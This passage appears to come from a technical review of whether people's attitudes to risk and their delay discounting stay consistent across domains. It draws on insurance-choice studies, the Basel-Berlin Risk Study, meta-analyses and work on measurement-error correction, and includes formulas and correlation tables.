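For each choice, Einav and colleagues ranked the employees by how much risk they took. They calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which would be 1 if the two rankings were identical and 0 if they were unrelated.

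| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| Retirement savings | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The correlations are all positive but vary widely. The correlation is highest between the two disability choices, at 0.59, followed by health and drug insurance, at 0.40. The other eight pairs of insurance choices average 0.21, and the five pairs that include retirement savings average 0.04.

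About 26 per cent of employees took the safest option in all five kinds of insurance. If the five choices had been unrelated, only about 11 per cent would have done so. About 5 per cent took the safest insurance throughout and also put all their contributions into the safest funds. That is close to the 4.4 per cent expected if cautious insurance buyers were no more cautious than other employees about their savings.

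Einav and colleagues also tested whether a person's other choices predicted each choice better than demographics such as age, sex, race, pay and length of service. The other five choices explained 10 to 37 per cent of the variation in each insurance choice, at least four times as much as demographics did. Much of this came from closely related pairs of choices. When the most closely related choice was left out, the rest explained 5 to 10 per cent, still at least one and a half times as much as demographics. For retirement savings, however, demographics explained more of the variation (4.3 per cent) than the insurance choices did (0.4 per cent).

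Demographics are a weak benchmark. All the other choices, demographics and medical claims together explained only about a quarter of the variation in health insurance choices.

Even if people's attitudes to risk were perfectly stable, the correlations between their choices would not be 1. Suppose dental cover is so cheap that everyone except the boldest employee buys it, while disability cover is so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. The correlation between the two purchases would be close to zero, even if each person had the same attitude to both risks. An earlier draft of *How general are risk preferences?* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2010) simulated employees who each had the same attitude to risk in every choice. The simulated correlations were about as high as the real ones between different kinds of insurance, but considerably higher than those between insurance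 and savings. The simulations depended on strong assumptions about beliefs and tastes, and the published paper relies on them much less.

Employees' choices over time also suggest that a single choice of plan is a poor measure of a person's attitude to risk. The health insurance menu changed in 2004, and the correlation between the same employees' choices in 2003 and 2004 was only 0.20. An employee's previous health plan therefore predicted their new one about as well as their current short-term disability plan did. Between 2004 and 2005, when the menu stayed the same, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.9, which Einav and colleagues attributed to inertia. Because most people simply kept their plan, the higher correlation is not good evidence that their risk attitudes were stable.

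### Explaining all six choices with one attitude to risk

In their second method, Einav and colleagues asked how many employees made six choices that a single degree of risk aversion could explain. They assumed that an employee values an option by this formula:

v = E[u(w − λ·c − p)]

Here w is the employee's wealth or income, p is the premium, and c is the employee's cost under that option. E is the average over possible costs, which the researchers took from the claims of similar employees. The function u contains the employee's risk aversion. The free parameter, λ (lambda), can differ between domains but is the same for every employee. A λ of 1 means people expect the correct costs, and a λ of 0.5 means they choose as though costs were half as large.

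Each choice then implies a range of risk aversion. Someone who pays for the safest plan must be risk-averse enough to find it worth the premium, and someone who takes a middle plan must lie between two limits. If all six ranges overlap, one degree of risk aversion can explain all six choices. Einav and colleagues searched for the values of λ, and of one other number that converts income into wealth, that made the ranges overlap for as many employees as possible.

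The best values produced an overlap for just over 30 per cent of employees. This includes the about 5 per cent who took the safest option every time, whose choices can always be explained by extreme caution. For the five insurance choices alone, the figure was 38 per cent, but 26 per cent had taken the safest option throughout. The model could therefore explain the choices of only about one in six of the employees who had taken some risk with their insurance.

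The drug and dental plans show how λ works. The least generous drug plan saved the average employee $181 in premiums compared with the safest, but added an expected $249 in costs. No risk-averse person who expected those costs should have chosen it, yet 24 per cent of employees did. The fitted λ for drugs was 0.55, which reduces the expected cost to $137 and makes that plan a reasonable choice for someone who is not very cautious. The less generous dental plan saved $96 and added only $45 in expected costs, but 70 per cent of employees paid for the more generous one, and the fitted λ for dental insurance was 1.49.

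When Einav and colleagues set every λ to 1, the level of risk aversion had to match as well as the ranking, and the share of employees whose choices they could explain fell to between 5 and 8 per cent (their text and table differ). Retirement savings caused most of the fall. The share rose to 28 per cent when they allowed a free λ for savings alone, and it was 31 per cent when they considered only the five insurance choices, with every λ set to 1.

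The study therefore supports some stability in how employees rank by risk aversion, but not in their level of risk aversion. A system that had learned an employee's risk aversion from health insurance would have to re-estimate the level before using it to interpret the employee's savings. Because λ is the same for everyone, the system could estimate it from other employees instead of separately for each person. But it would need savings choices from people whose risk aversion it had already measured in another domain, and the result would fit fewer than a third of them.

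We also can't tell from the fitted λ whether anyone made a mistake. Einav and colleagues describe it as a biased belief about costs but say it also includes the effects of how the company presented the options and how far ahead people were planning. Some employees who took the cheap drug plan probably knew they seldom needed prescriptions, but the model assigned them their group's average costs.

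### Testing the level of risk aversion

Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, had already tested the level of risk aversion, using three deductible choices that the same households made in car and home insurance. These choices are much more alike than a dental plan and a retirement account, which made stable preferences easier to find.

A household's choice of deductible indicates its risk aversion, much as a choice among the Alcoa plans does. Suppose a household has a 4 per cent chance of making a claim and pays $40 a year to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The lower deductible saves it $20 a year on average, so it is paying twice the expected benefit and must be fairly risk averse. If the same household will not pay even $25 for an equally valuable reduction on another policy, no single degree of risk aversion explains both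 decisions.

To make this comparison, Barseghyan and colleagues needed each household's chance of making a claim. They assumed that claims arrive at random at a steady rate, which differs between households and types of cover, and that each household knows its own rate. They also assumed that households maximise expected utility. Under these assumptions, they rejected the hypothesis that each household was equally risk averse across the choices, and the result held under several changes to the assumptions. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars. A system that measured such a household's risk aversion from its car insurance and applied it to its home insurance would underestimate how much home cover the household would buy.

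Einav and colleagues point out that any test of this kind also tests the model it relies on. If households misjudge probabilities but the model assumes they don't, the error will appear as risk aversion in the estimates. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) found in *The Nature of Risk Preferences* that households choosing deductibles behaved as though small probabilities were substantially larger than they were.

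A stable error in judging probabilities can make preferences look unstable. Suppose someone always treats a 2 per cent chance as 6 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as 14 per cent. They will pay up to three times the expected benefit to insure against the rarer event, but only up to 1.4 times to insure against the more common one. An observer who assumed this person judged probabilities accurately would infer two levels of risk aversion, while one who knew about the distortion could explain both purchases with one rule. This is the most encouraging possibility for learning errors once, but it would require the same distortion to hold in every domain.

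The Alcoa estimates give some reason to doubt that. For health, drugs and both kinds of disability insurance, the best values of λ were between 0.42 and 0.55, as though employees underestimated their costs, whereas the households choosing deductibles seemed to overestimate their risks. A correction fitted to one group could push estimates for the other in the wrong direction, although the two models are too different to compare directly and λ includes much besides beliefs.

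Even the ranking may fail to carry over when the stakes are very different. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared households' choices of deductibles on three kinds of property insurance with their choices of limits on two kinds of liability insurance. The households' ranking was stable across choices with similar stakes, but not across choices with very different ones. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. The stakes in the six Alcoa choices were fairly similar, so the correlations there may be higher than those between choices about, say, a phone warranty and a mortgage.

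### Why the same person may look inconsistent

Inertia does not appear to explain the weak link between insurance and savings, although many employees had chosen their funds years earlier. Einav and colleagues checked about 1,000 recent recruits, who had all made their savings choices within the previous two years. After adjusting for the prices each employee faced, the correlation between health insurance and savings was 0.01 among these recruits and 0.06 in the whole sample.

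Differences in health could instead make attitudes to risk look more consistent than they are. Someone who expects to be ill has good reason to buy more health, drug and disability cover, whatever their attitude to risk. When the researchers adjusted for the claims predicted from each employee's characteristics and the claims the employee later made, the average correlation fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. This suggests that differences in health explain little of the correlation, though employees may know things about their health that aren't in claims records.

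Savings held outside the company might also affect these choices, because a person with safe investments elsewhere can take more risk with their savings at work. Einav and colleagues matched about a third of the employees to public records of their homes. Among people with similar housing wealth, the link between insurance and savings choices was just as weak.

A single number may also be unable to describe a person's attitude to risk. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, note that measured risk aversion predicts real behaviour inconsistently. Measurement error may partly explain this, but they also point to other traits such as prudence, which affects how much people save when their future income becomes less certain. A planner fitted with risk aversion alone would miss these traits.

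Some employees may also have misunderstood the options. Einav and colleagues found a stronger link between health insurance and savings among employees who were older, better paid or had been with the company longer, and among those who adjusted their investments during the year. The correlation was 0.08 for the best-paid quarter or so and 0.03 for the worst-paid. It was 0.06 for employees over 55 and 0.03 for those under 35, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Einav and colleagues suggest that financially sophisticated people may have more consistent attitudes, or may make fewer mistakes in turning the same attitudes into choices.

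The second method supported this for age but not for pay. A single degree of risk aversion could explain all six choices for 35 per cent of employees over 55 and 28 per cent of those under 35. By pay, the figures were 21 per cent for the best-paid employees and 40 per cent for the worst-paid. Older employees may be more consistent, but the evidence on pay depends on the method.

People may also overlook some of the options. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) models households that choose the best deductible from among the ones they notice. A household that never looks at the low deductibles will seem willing to take risks, however cautious it is. The model closely matched the combinations of deductibles that households chose across home insurance and two kinds of car insurance. In the model's estimates, households were strongly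 risk averse on average but considered high deductibles more often than low ones.

Barseghyan and Molinari (2023) later modeled the two kinds of car insurance in *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare*, assuming that each household has the same attitude to risk in both. They consider this assumption credible because the two kinds are so similar, and they attribute seemingly incompatible choices to overlooked options. In their model, the deductibles a household considers on one policy can depend on those it considers on the other. An observer would then have to learn what people overlook for each combination of policies, even if their attitude to risk never changed.

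## Risk taking measured in many ways in the same people

The weak correlations among the Alcoa employees' choices could mean that each person's attitude really differed from one risk to another, or just that a single choice of plan is a crude measure. Psychologists can come closer to separating these explanations by giving the same people dozens of tests of risk taking and repeating them months later. If a person seems bold on one test and timid on the next, a model fitted to the first will predict the second poorly.

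Researchers measure risk taking in three main ways. Propensity measures are self-descriptions, such as a rating of how willing you generally are to take risks. Frequency measures are reports of real activity, such as the number of cigarettes you smoke a day. Behavioural measures are choices in a set task, such as picking between lotteries, usually with money at stake. Economists generally prefer behavioural measures because people who stand to win or lose money have a reason to answer truthfully.

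### Thirty-nine measures in one day

The Basel-Berlin Risk Study compared all three kinds of measure in 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*). Each participant spent a day in a laboratory and completed 39 measures: 22 propensity, 8 frequency and 9 behavioural. In one behavioural task, participants earned points by pumping up a simulated balloon and lost them if it burst. In another, they decided how many cards to turn over from a set of winning and losing cards. They also watched videos of traffic and indicated when a manoeuvre became too risky, and they chose between lotteries in several formats. Berlin participants received about 80 euros for the day, plus a 10-euro bonus that they could double or lose through their choices.

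The researchers adjusted the scores for age, sex and study centre, then correlated every measure with every other. The correlations averaged 0.20 among propensity measures, 0.18 among frequency measures and 0.08 among behavioural measures. The average correlation between behavioural and propensity measures was 0.06. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.08 means someone in the bolder half on one task has about a 53 per cent chance of being in the bolder half on another. At 0.20, the chance is about 56 per cent.

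Ordinary correlations can miss a relationship that doesn't follow a straight line, so Frey and colleagues also ranked all the participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. These averages spread widely across people if each person keeps roughly the same rank on every measure, and bunch near the middle if the ranks are random. The averages for the behavioural tasks were almost as bunched as random ones, while those for the propensity measures fell between random ranking and perfect consistency.

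### One general factor, and what it leaves out

Weak correlations between individual measures can still add up to something, if all the measures pick up a little of the same trait. To look for such a trait, the researchers fitted a bifactor model, which treats each person's score on a measure as a sum:

score = a·R + b·F + e

R is the person's position on a general factor that can affect every measure. F is their position on a narrower factor that affects only a few measures, and e is everything left over, including random error. The weights a and b differ from measure to measure. Because the model keeps the factors uncorrelated, the researchers could calculate how much of the variation in each measure came from R and how much from the narrower factors. The seven narrower factors were health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries.

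Together, the factors explained 31 per cent of the variation in the measures. R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. Similar models explain 50 per cent of the variation in tests of intelligence and 62 per cent in measures of mental illness. R explained a substantial part of the variation in many self-descriptions and reports of real activity, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. Under a stricter standard for including measures, 13 of the 39 remained, none of them behavioural, and the model explained 53 per cent of their variation.

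Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants took all the tests again. The correlation between a person's two scores averaged 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures. For R it was 0.85, which is why Frey and colleagues compare risk preference to a major personality trait. The narrower factors, which capture risk taking particular to one area of life, were much less stable than R.

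R is evidence of something shared across domains, at least in how people describe themselves. People who report taking risks with their health also tend to report taking them in sport and at work, and the score on the health questionnaire alone correlated with R at 0.79. But everyone took the tests in the same order, with most of the questionnaires in a single block at the end of the day, so answers to one may have influenced answers to the next. Frey and colleagues reply that the behavioural tasks were also presented together and their results still didn't agree. This is only partly reassuring, because two questionnaires resemble each other much more than the balloon task resembles the card task.

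### A much larger collection of measures

Results from one day of testing young adults in two cities could be unusual. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the original data from 33 long-running studies, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. It sorts the measures into 14 domains, including investment, driving, smoking and recreation.

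Frey's team could not tell how much of the change in a person's score over six months was random error and how much was a real change in the person. With retests at many different intervals, Bagaïni and colleagues could estimate the two separately. They fitted a curve:

r(t) = rel × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

The correlation between two tests taken t years apart is r(t). The reliability, rel, is the value of r(t) at t = 0, before anyone has had time to change. The number c is the share of the reliable differences between people that comes from things that can change, such as their circumstances, and s is how much those things persist from one year to the next. As t grows, r(t) falls from rel towards rel × (1 − c).

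The average reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures, so about three-quarters of the differences between people on a typical behavioural measure were random error. Reliability varied most among the frequency measures, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

The correlation between two different measures averaged 0.17. It averaged 0.41 within the propensity category, 0.21 within the frequency category and 0.20 within the behavioural category. Between categories, it was 0.15 for behavioural and propensity measures, 0.06 for propensity and frequency measures, and 0.02 for behavioural and frequency measures.

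Bagaïni and colleagues then asked why some pairs of measures agreed more than others. The most important characteristic they examined was whether both measures concerned the same domain, which explained 11.2 per cent of the variation in agreement. Whether both belonged to the same category explained another 7.5 per cent. Both results are discouraging for an observer who wants to learn about a person in one domain and apply the lesson in another. The behavioural average of 0.20 is also of limited use for that aim, because the behavioural measures covered only four domains, all related to finance. It provides almost no evidence about whether someone who gambles cautiously also takes care of their health.

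### Could the disagreement be noise?

An obvious reply is that these tests are too noisy to agree, even if the underlying attitude is the same in all of them. Researchers have a standard correction for this. They divide the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx · r_yy)

r_xy is the observed correlation between measures x and y, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. The result is an estimate of what their correlation would be without random error. When both measures have the same reliability, the denominator equals that reliability.

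The behavioural tasks in Basel and Berlin had an average correlation of 0.08 with each other and an average retest correlation of 0.46. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.17, so the tasks would have little in common even without noise. For the behavioural measures in the larger collection, the same calculation gives 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, which would mean that those tasks measure nearly the same thing and noise lowers the correlations between them.

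The table applies the formula to the average for each kind of pair.

| Pair of measures | Basel-Berlin, observed | Basel-Berlin, corrected | Larger collection, observed | Larger collection, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two behavioural | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two propensity | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Behavioural and propensity | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
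| Propensity and frequency | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Behavioural and frequency | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The two behavioural figures differ partly because they come from different tests. Frey's team chose a wide range of tasks, from balloons to traffic videos, while the larger collection consists of finance-related tasks that are probably more alike. Each figure is also a ratio of two averages, which can differ from the average of the ratios for individual pairs. In the larger collection, the two averages do not cover exactly the same studies, because some studies repeated a measure but had no second measure to compare it with.

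Both figures also combine correlations between different measures taken in the same session or survey round with reliability estimated from tests taken months or years apart. If a participant is tired or in a reckless mood, all of that day's scores shift together. This raises the correlation between two tasks on the same day and lowers the correlation between the same task on two days, so the corrected figure is too high.

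*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) cites an earlier experiment on gambles with unknown probabilities. People's attitudes in money decisions and in medical ones correlated at 0.34 to 0.42, but each attitude correlated with its own retest at only 0.29 to 0.32. Dividing any figure in the first range by any figure in the second, to correct for measurement error, gives more than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. This could be due to chance, or to something about the day that affected people's answers in both domains.

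Very low reliabilities make the problem worse, because a small error in a small divisor changes the corrected correlation a lot. In the larger collection, the 95 per cent interval for the behavioural reliability runs from 0.17 to 0.34. A reliability of 0.34 gives a corrected correlation of 0.59, but 0.17 gives 1.18, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The Basel-Berlin interval runs from 0.29 to 0.63, which gives corrected correlations from 0.28 down to 0.13.

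The correction can be unstable even within one experiment, as Zhu and colleagues' own data show. Participants considered a gamble for which two forecasters gave different chances of winning. One task measured the guaranteed sum that each participant considered as good as the gamble, and another measured the exact probability of winning that they considered as good. Scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.05 in the first session and at 0.16 nine days later, when about three-quarters of the participants returned. Correcting for the tasks' retest correlations of 0.50 and 0.24 raises these figures to 0.14 and 0.46. The average answer on the second task was 44.3 per cent in both sessions, even though individual participants' answers were not stable.

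For these reasons, neither 0.17 nor 0.80 is a trustworthy estimate. Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations pair by pair and found that some rose implausibly high. They did not build a model on the results, citing advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7. But the gap between the behavioural tasks and the other measures remained after the correction. The bottom row of the table is also consistent with this gap, since the link between set tasks and reported real activity is about 0.05 in both studies.

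Bagaïni and colleagues tested the noise explanation in another way. If noise were the main reason measures disagree, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones. Yet reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in agreement. Smoking reports, for instance, are very reliable, but you could know exactly how much someone smokes and still know little about how they invest. This is good evidence that noise doesn't explain the general pattern across all three categories. It is weaker evidence about the behavioural measures alone, because few of them were reliable enough to compare with the rest.

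### Asking the same question twice

The best case for the noise explanation comes from economists who built repeated measurements into their experiments. *Experimenting with Measurement Error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) introduces a correction that uses two versions of the same test. Suppose a person's two scores are x₁ = x + e₁ and x₂ = x + e₂, where x is the true attitude and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated errors. Anything the two scores share must then come from x. The method uses each score in turn to predict the other, and keeps only the predictable part when comparing the test with a different one. It doesn't need a separate estimate of reliability from a retest months later.

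Gillen and colleagues applied this correction to repeated surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. They compared three lottery or investment tasks and one self-rating. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.19 to 0.71 after it. Anyone relying on the uncorrected figures would have seriously underestimated how consistent some of the students were.

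Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, also measured risk taking in several ways, in 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Participants completed three types of price list, which is a series of choices between two options. One option improves from row to row, and the row at which a person switches to it indicates how much risk they will accept. In another task, participants divided 75 euros between an earlier payment and a later one that might not arrive. They also rated their willingness to take risks in general and with their finances, career and health.

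| Measures compared | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different types of price list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Price lists and the divided payment | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Self-ratings (general, finances, career, health) | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Self-ratings and tasks | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

These results help explain how 0.17 and 0.80 could come from the same formula. Noise hid most of the agreement between tasks in nearly the same format. It hid much less between tasks in different formats, and removing it left self-ratings and tasks only weakly related. The corrected correlation will therefore be much higher for a set of similar tasks than for a varied set.

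A shared format may also help a person's attitude to risk carry over between domains. In the earlier experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people also faced known probabilities, and their attitudes to risk in money and medical decisions correlated at 0.48 to 0.54. Retests of the same attitudes correlated at 0.46 to 0.61, so moving from money to medicine apparently changed the answers little more than the passage of time did. This is one of the more encouraging results for learning about a person in one domain and applying it in another, but the choices were hypothetical or small-scale, and their format was more uniform than that of real decisions about money and medicine usually is.

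Repeating a question removes only errors that differ between the two answers. If someone misreads a price list in the same way both times, the misreading stays in the estimate of their attitude to risk. This flaw is minor for most economists' purposes but serious for an observer trying to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, because a systematic bias is an error that a person repeats.

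### How the options can make a person look cautious

Some of the disagreement between tasks may come from consistent errors. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) gives an example with pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the riskier lottery pays $85 or $20 with equal chances and the safer one pays $60 or $40, so the riskier one is worth more on average ($52.50 against $50). In another pair, the riskier lottery pays $80 or $20 and the safer one pays $65 or $40, so the safer one is worth more. Someone who cares only about the average payout will look bold when choosing between pairs of the first kind and cautious with pairs of the second.

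Suppose a second person also cares only about the average payout, but makes slips and picks the better lottery just 70 per cent of the time. On the first kind of pair, this person takes the riskier lottery 70 per cent of the time and looks more cautious than the first person, who always takes it. On the second kind, they take the riskier lottery 30 per cent of the time and look bolder than the first person, who never takes it. Their order on apparent risk taking reverses, although neither person seeks or avoids risk. In the Boltzmann model, they have the same reward function but different betas, and each person's beta is the same for both kinds of pair.

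The tasks in the Basel-Berlin study do differ in this way. On the balloon task, participants who took more risks tended to earn more. The correlation between risk and return was 0.70, compared with −0.25 on the card task. Olschewski and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people with better working memory took more risks with the balloon and fewer with the cards, as one would expect if they were better at finding the profitable choice.

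A low correlation between two risk scores doesn't prove that a person's planner has changed. An observer with the right model of the errors might be able to explain two contradictory scores without assuming that the person changed between tasks. But the observer would have to separate skill and carelessness from attitude to risk on each task, and a count of risky choices combines all three.

### Preferences worked out on the spot

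Frey and colleagues favour a more radical explanation for why behavioural tasks give conflicting results. According to the constructed-preferences approach, people often have no settled preference and work one out when asked, using whatever the situation brings to mind. A rising balloon may make people think about the moment it bursts, while a table of probabilities may prompt them to do arithmetic. The same person then forms a different preference in each task, and neither is a distorted version of the other. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about domains: people may treat a gamble as a matter of calculation or luck, but a medical decision can also raise moral concerns.

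This explanation and the noise explanation lead to different predictions. If noise is the problem, combining several tasks should average out the errors and produce a more stable score. If people construct their preferences from the details of each task, repeating a task will make its score steadier without bringing it closer to the scores on other tasks. In the Basel-Berlin study, combining several lottery tasks into one factor did not make the result much more stable over six months, whereas combining self-descriptions and reports of activity into R produced one of the most stable scores in the study. Frey and colleagues suggest that the lottery factor reflects a temporary state. The lottery result counts against the simplest version of the noise explanation, but it doesn't establish that people construct their preferences, since real attitudes to lotteries could also change within six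 months.

Constructed preferences would also explain why similar price lists agree better with each other, since they present people with much the same cues. The stability of self-descriptions seems harder to explain, but Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer such questions by recalling typical episodes from their own lives. Someone who remembers the same motorcycle trip each time will give much the same answer.

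Another possible explanation is that the sums at stake in Basel and Berlin were too small to make people think carefully. Frey and colleagues answer that the questionnaires agreed with one another even though they offered no payment for particular answers. Bokern and colleagues' results are a better reply. Their participants played for larger stakes, up to 186 euros, although only one in five received any payment from the tasks. Choices on the tasks were still only weakly related to self-ratings. Bagaïni and colleagues add that a tightly structured task may leave little room for personal differences to show, and that scores may partly reflect how well people handle numbers.

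If people construct their preferences, many of their choices may have no hidden preference behind them to recover, like the choice of cake or fruit that Infante and colleagues described. People might still construct preferences by regular rules, such as giving extra weight to whatever a display makes prominent. An observer could try to learn those rules, but would need to know how each choice was presented as well as who made it.

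### Self-descriptions and actual choices

Self-descriptions are the most stable measures, so a system could ask people how they feel about risk. This predicts behaviour better than setting them tasks. Bokern and colleagues linked participants' answers to official Dutch records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment, and to reports of hand-washing and social distancing during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each self-rating was related to at least six of the seven types of behaviour they examined. After the correction for noise, people who rated themselves one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to have investments, compared with an overall rate of 30 per cent. No task was related to more than three of the seven types, and the relationships tended to be small. Task difficulty did not seem to explain this, as most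 participants understood the tasks well.

To interpret a choice as well as predict it, the observer needs a planner. A self-rating of 7 out of 10 can't serve as one, because it doesn't specify how much the person would pay to avoid a given gamble or how often they would choose the worse option by mistake. The observer could try to estimate both from set tasks, where the options and probabilities are known, but self-descriptions are least useful for predicting choices in those tasks. Even R, which is highly stable, explained almost none of the differences between people on them.

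A self-description also combines what a person wants with the errors they make. Suppose two people rate themselves as willing to take financial risks and have put their savings into shares. One understands that shares can lose half their value and accepts the risk for higher returns. The other believes that shares hardly ever fall. The ratings correctly predict that both will invest, and would probably be the same next year. But only the second person is making a mistake, and an observer could not tell from the ratings whose choice to correct.

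## Discounting of money, food, drugs and effort

People's choices about delay are steadier than their choices in most tests of risk taking. *Delay discounting of different outcomes* (Odum, Becker and colleagues, 2020) cites one experiment in which people's discount rates for money correlated at 0.91 with their rates a week later, and another in which the correlation was still 0.72 after two years. Behavioural measures of risk taking had an average reliability of only 0.25 in the collection by Bagaïni and colleagues. The higher reliability of delay discounting makes it easier to test whether someone who is impatient about money is also impatient about food, drugs or health. However, impatience, like caution, may be a preference and not an error.

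### Measuring a discount rate

*The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024) describes the usual procedure. A person chooses between $100 now and $100 in 30 days, and generally takes the money now. The experimenter then lowers the immediate sum until the person would rather wait. Someone who would take $55 now, but wait for the $100 rather than take $45, has an indifference point of about $50. The experimenter repeats this with other delays and fits a curve to the results. The sums are usually hypothetical, but experiments comparing hypothetical and real money have found no difference in discounting.

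The most common curve is the hyperbolic one that Evans and colleagues gave their simulated walkers:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person now, and k is the discount rate. If $100 in 30 days is worth $50 now, then 1 + 30k = 2, so k is 1/30 per day.

This person can reverse a choice as the rewards get closer. They will take $60 today over $100 in 30 days. But if both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the $60 is worth $20 to them now and the $100 is worth $25, so they plan to wait for the $100. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay would never make this reversal.

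### Steeper rates for almost everything except money

Odum's team reviewed studies that measured the discounting of money and at least one other outcome. To compare the discount rates (k), they used only studies with the same delays for both outcomes and equivalent amounts, such as $10 and $10 worth of cigarettes. They divided the k for the other outcome by the sum of the two k's, so a result above 0.5 means steeper discounting of the other outcome. The result was above 0.5 in 98 per cent of the comparisons and averaged 0.76, which corresponds to a k about three times as high as the one for money.

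That is a large change in level. If the person in the example had a k of 1/10 for food, they would value $100 worth of food in 30 days at $25 now. An observer who had measured their k with money would expect them to value it at $50.

Researchers first noticed that people addicted to heroin or cigarettes discounted their drug more steeply than money, and suspected that this was because they wanted to avoid withdrawal. But in 2001 the psychologist Nancy Petry found that people who had never had a drinking problem also discounted alcohol more steeply than money. Later experiments found the same for food.

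Odum and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that people expect to want the thing less in future. For example, students in their laboratory most often name pizza as their favourite food, and people eat less pizza as they get older. The other is that many things lose objective value with time, as perishable food does. A rare exception to the general pattern, from a period of economic instability in Thailand, fits this second explanation. People there discounted 100 kg of rice less steeply than 2,000 baht, probably because rice keeps and inflation was eroding the value of the money.

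If these explanations are right, much of the difference between a person's discount rates does not come from how they handle delay. A student who expects to tire of pizza is predicting their own tastes, and that prediction belongs in the reward function. An observer who attributed all of k to the planner would count the prediction as impatience.

Some differences are harder to explain as sensible forecasts. In an experiment from the same laboratory, people discounted "handfuls of quarters" more steeply than dollars. Quarters described by number were discounted much like dollars, so the inconvenience of carrying coins was not the reason. Describing the amount vaguely was enough to change the discount rate, even though both rewards were money.

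### How far people keep their rank

To test whether people keep their rank despite these changes in level, Odum's team collected 86 correlations, from 38 studies, between how steeply people discount money and how steeply they discount something else. All but three were positive, and the average was 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the more impatient half for money has about a 61 per cent chance of being in the more impatient half for the other outcome.

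The average hides some variation between outcomes:

| Outcome compared with money | Average correlation with money (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---:|
| Cigarettes, heroin or marijuana | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Alcohol | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Food, candy and soft drinks | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Entertainment, exercise, social activities and others | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| Vouchers and gift cards | 0.12 to 0.63 |
| Health or freedom | 0.10 to 0.42 |
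| Sex | 0.04 to 0.26 |

Odum and her co-authors conclude that discounting is partly a lasting trait of the person and partly a state that varies with the situation and the outcome. As evidence for the trait, they also cite findings that identical twins have more similar discount rates than fraternal twins. A small experiment illustrates both the trait and the state. Twenty people with gambling problems made choices about money in a betting facility and, about a week apart, somewhere like a coffee shop. They discounted more steeply in the betting facility, but their rates in the two places correlated at 0.88. Measuring them only outside the betting facility would therefore have shown who was most impatient inside it, but would have underestimated how impatient they were there.

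The ranking changes much more between outcomes than it did between places in that experiment. Measurement error is probably not the main reason. If both measures were as reliable as money discounting is on retest, correcting the average correlation of 0.35 for measurement error would raise it only to between 0.38 and 0.49.

Bailey, Romeu and Finn (2021), in *The problems with delay discounting*, are much more sceptical of the evidence for a trait. They argue that a person's rate on one task gives only modest information about their performance even on very similar tasks, and they cite analyses of discounting across five outcomes in which a single factor did not best explain the results. This is compatible with the correlations in the review. The average of 0.35 is clearly above zero, but it means that one rate accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in another, which is very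 little for an observer who wants to interpret one person's choices. The disagreement is mostly about how much a discount rate must predict to count as a trait.

An online experiment with 471 American undergraduates shows how the correlations depend on how similar the outcomes are. The students made 80 hypothetical choices between a smaller amount now and a larger amount after a delay of a week to three years. The rewards were dollars, candy bars, bags of chips and bottles of beer.

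| | Money | Candy | Chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candy | 0.34 | | |
| Chips | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Beer | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

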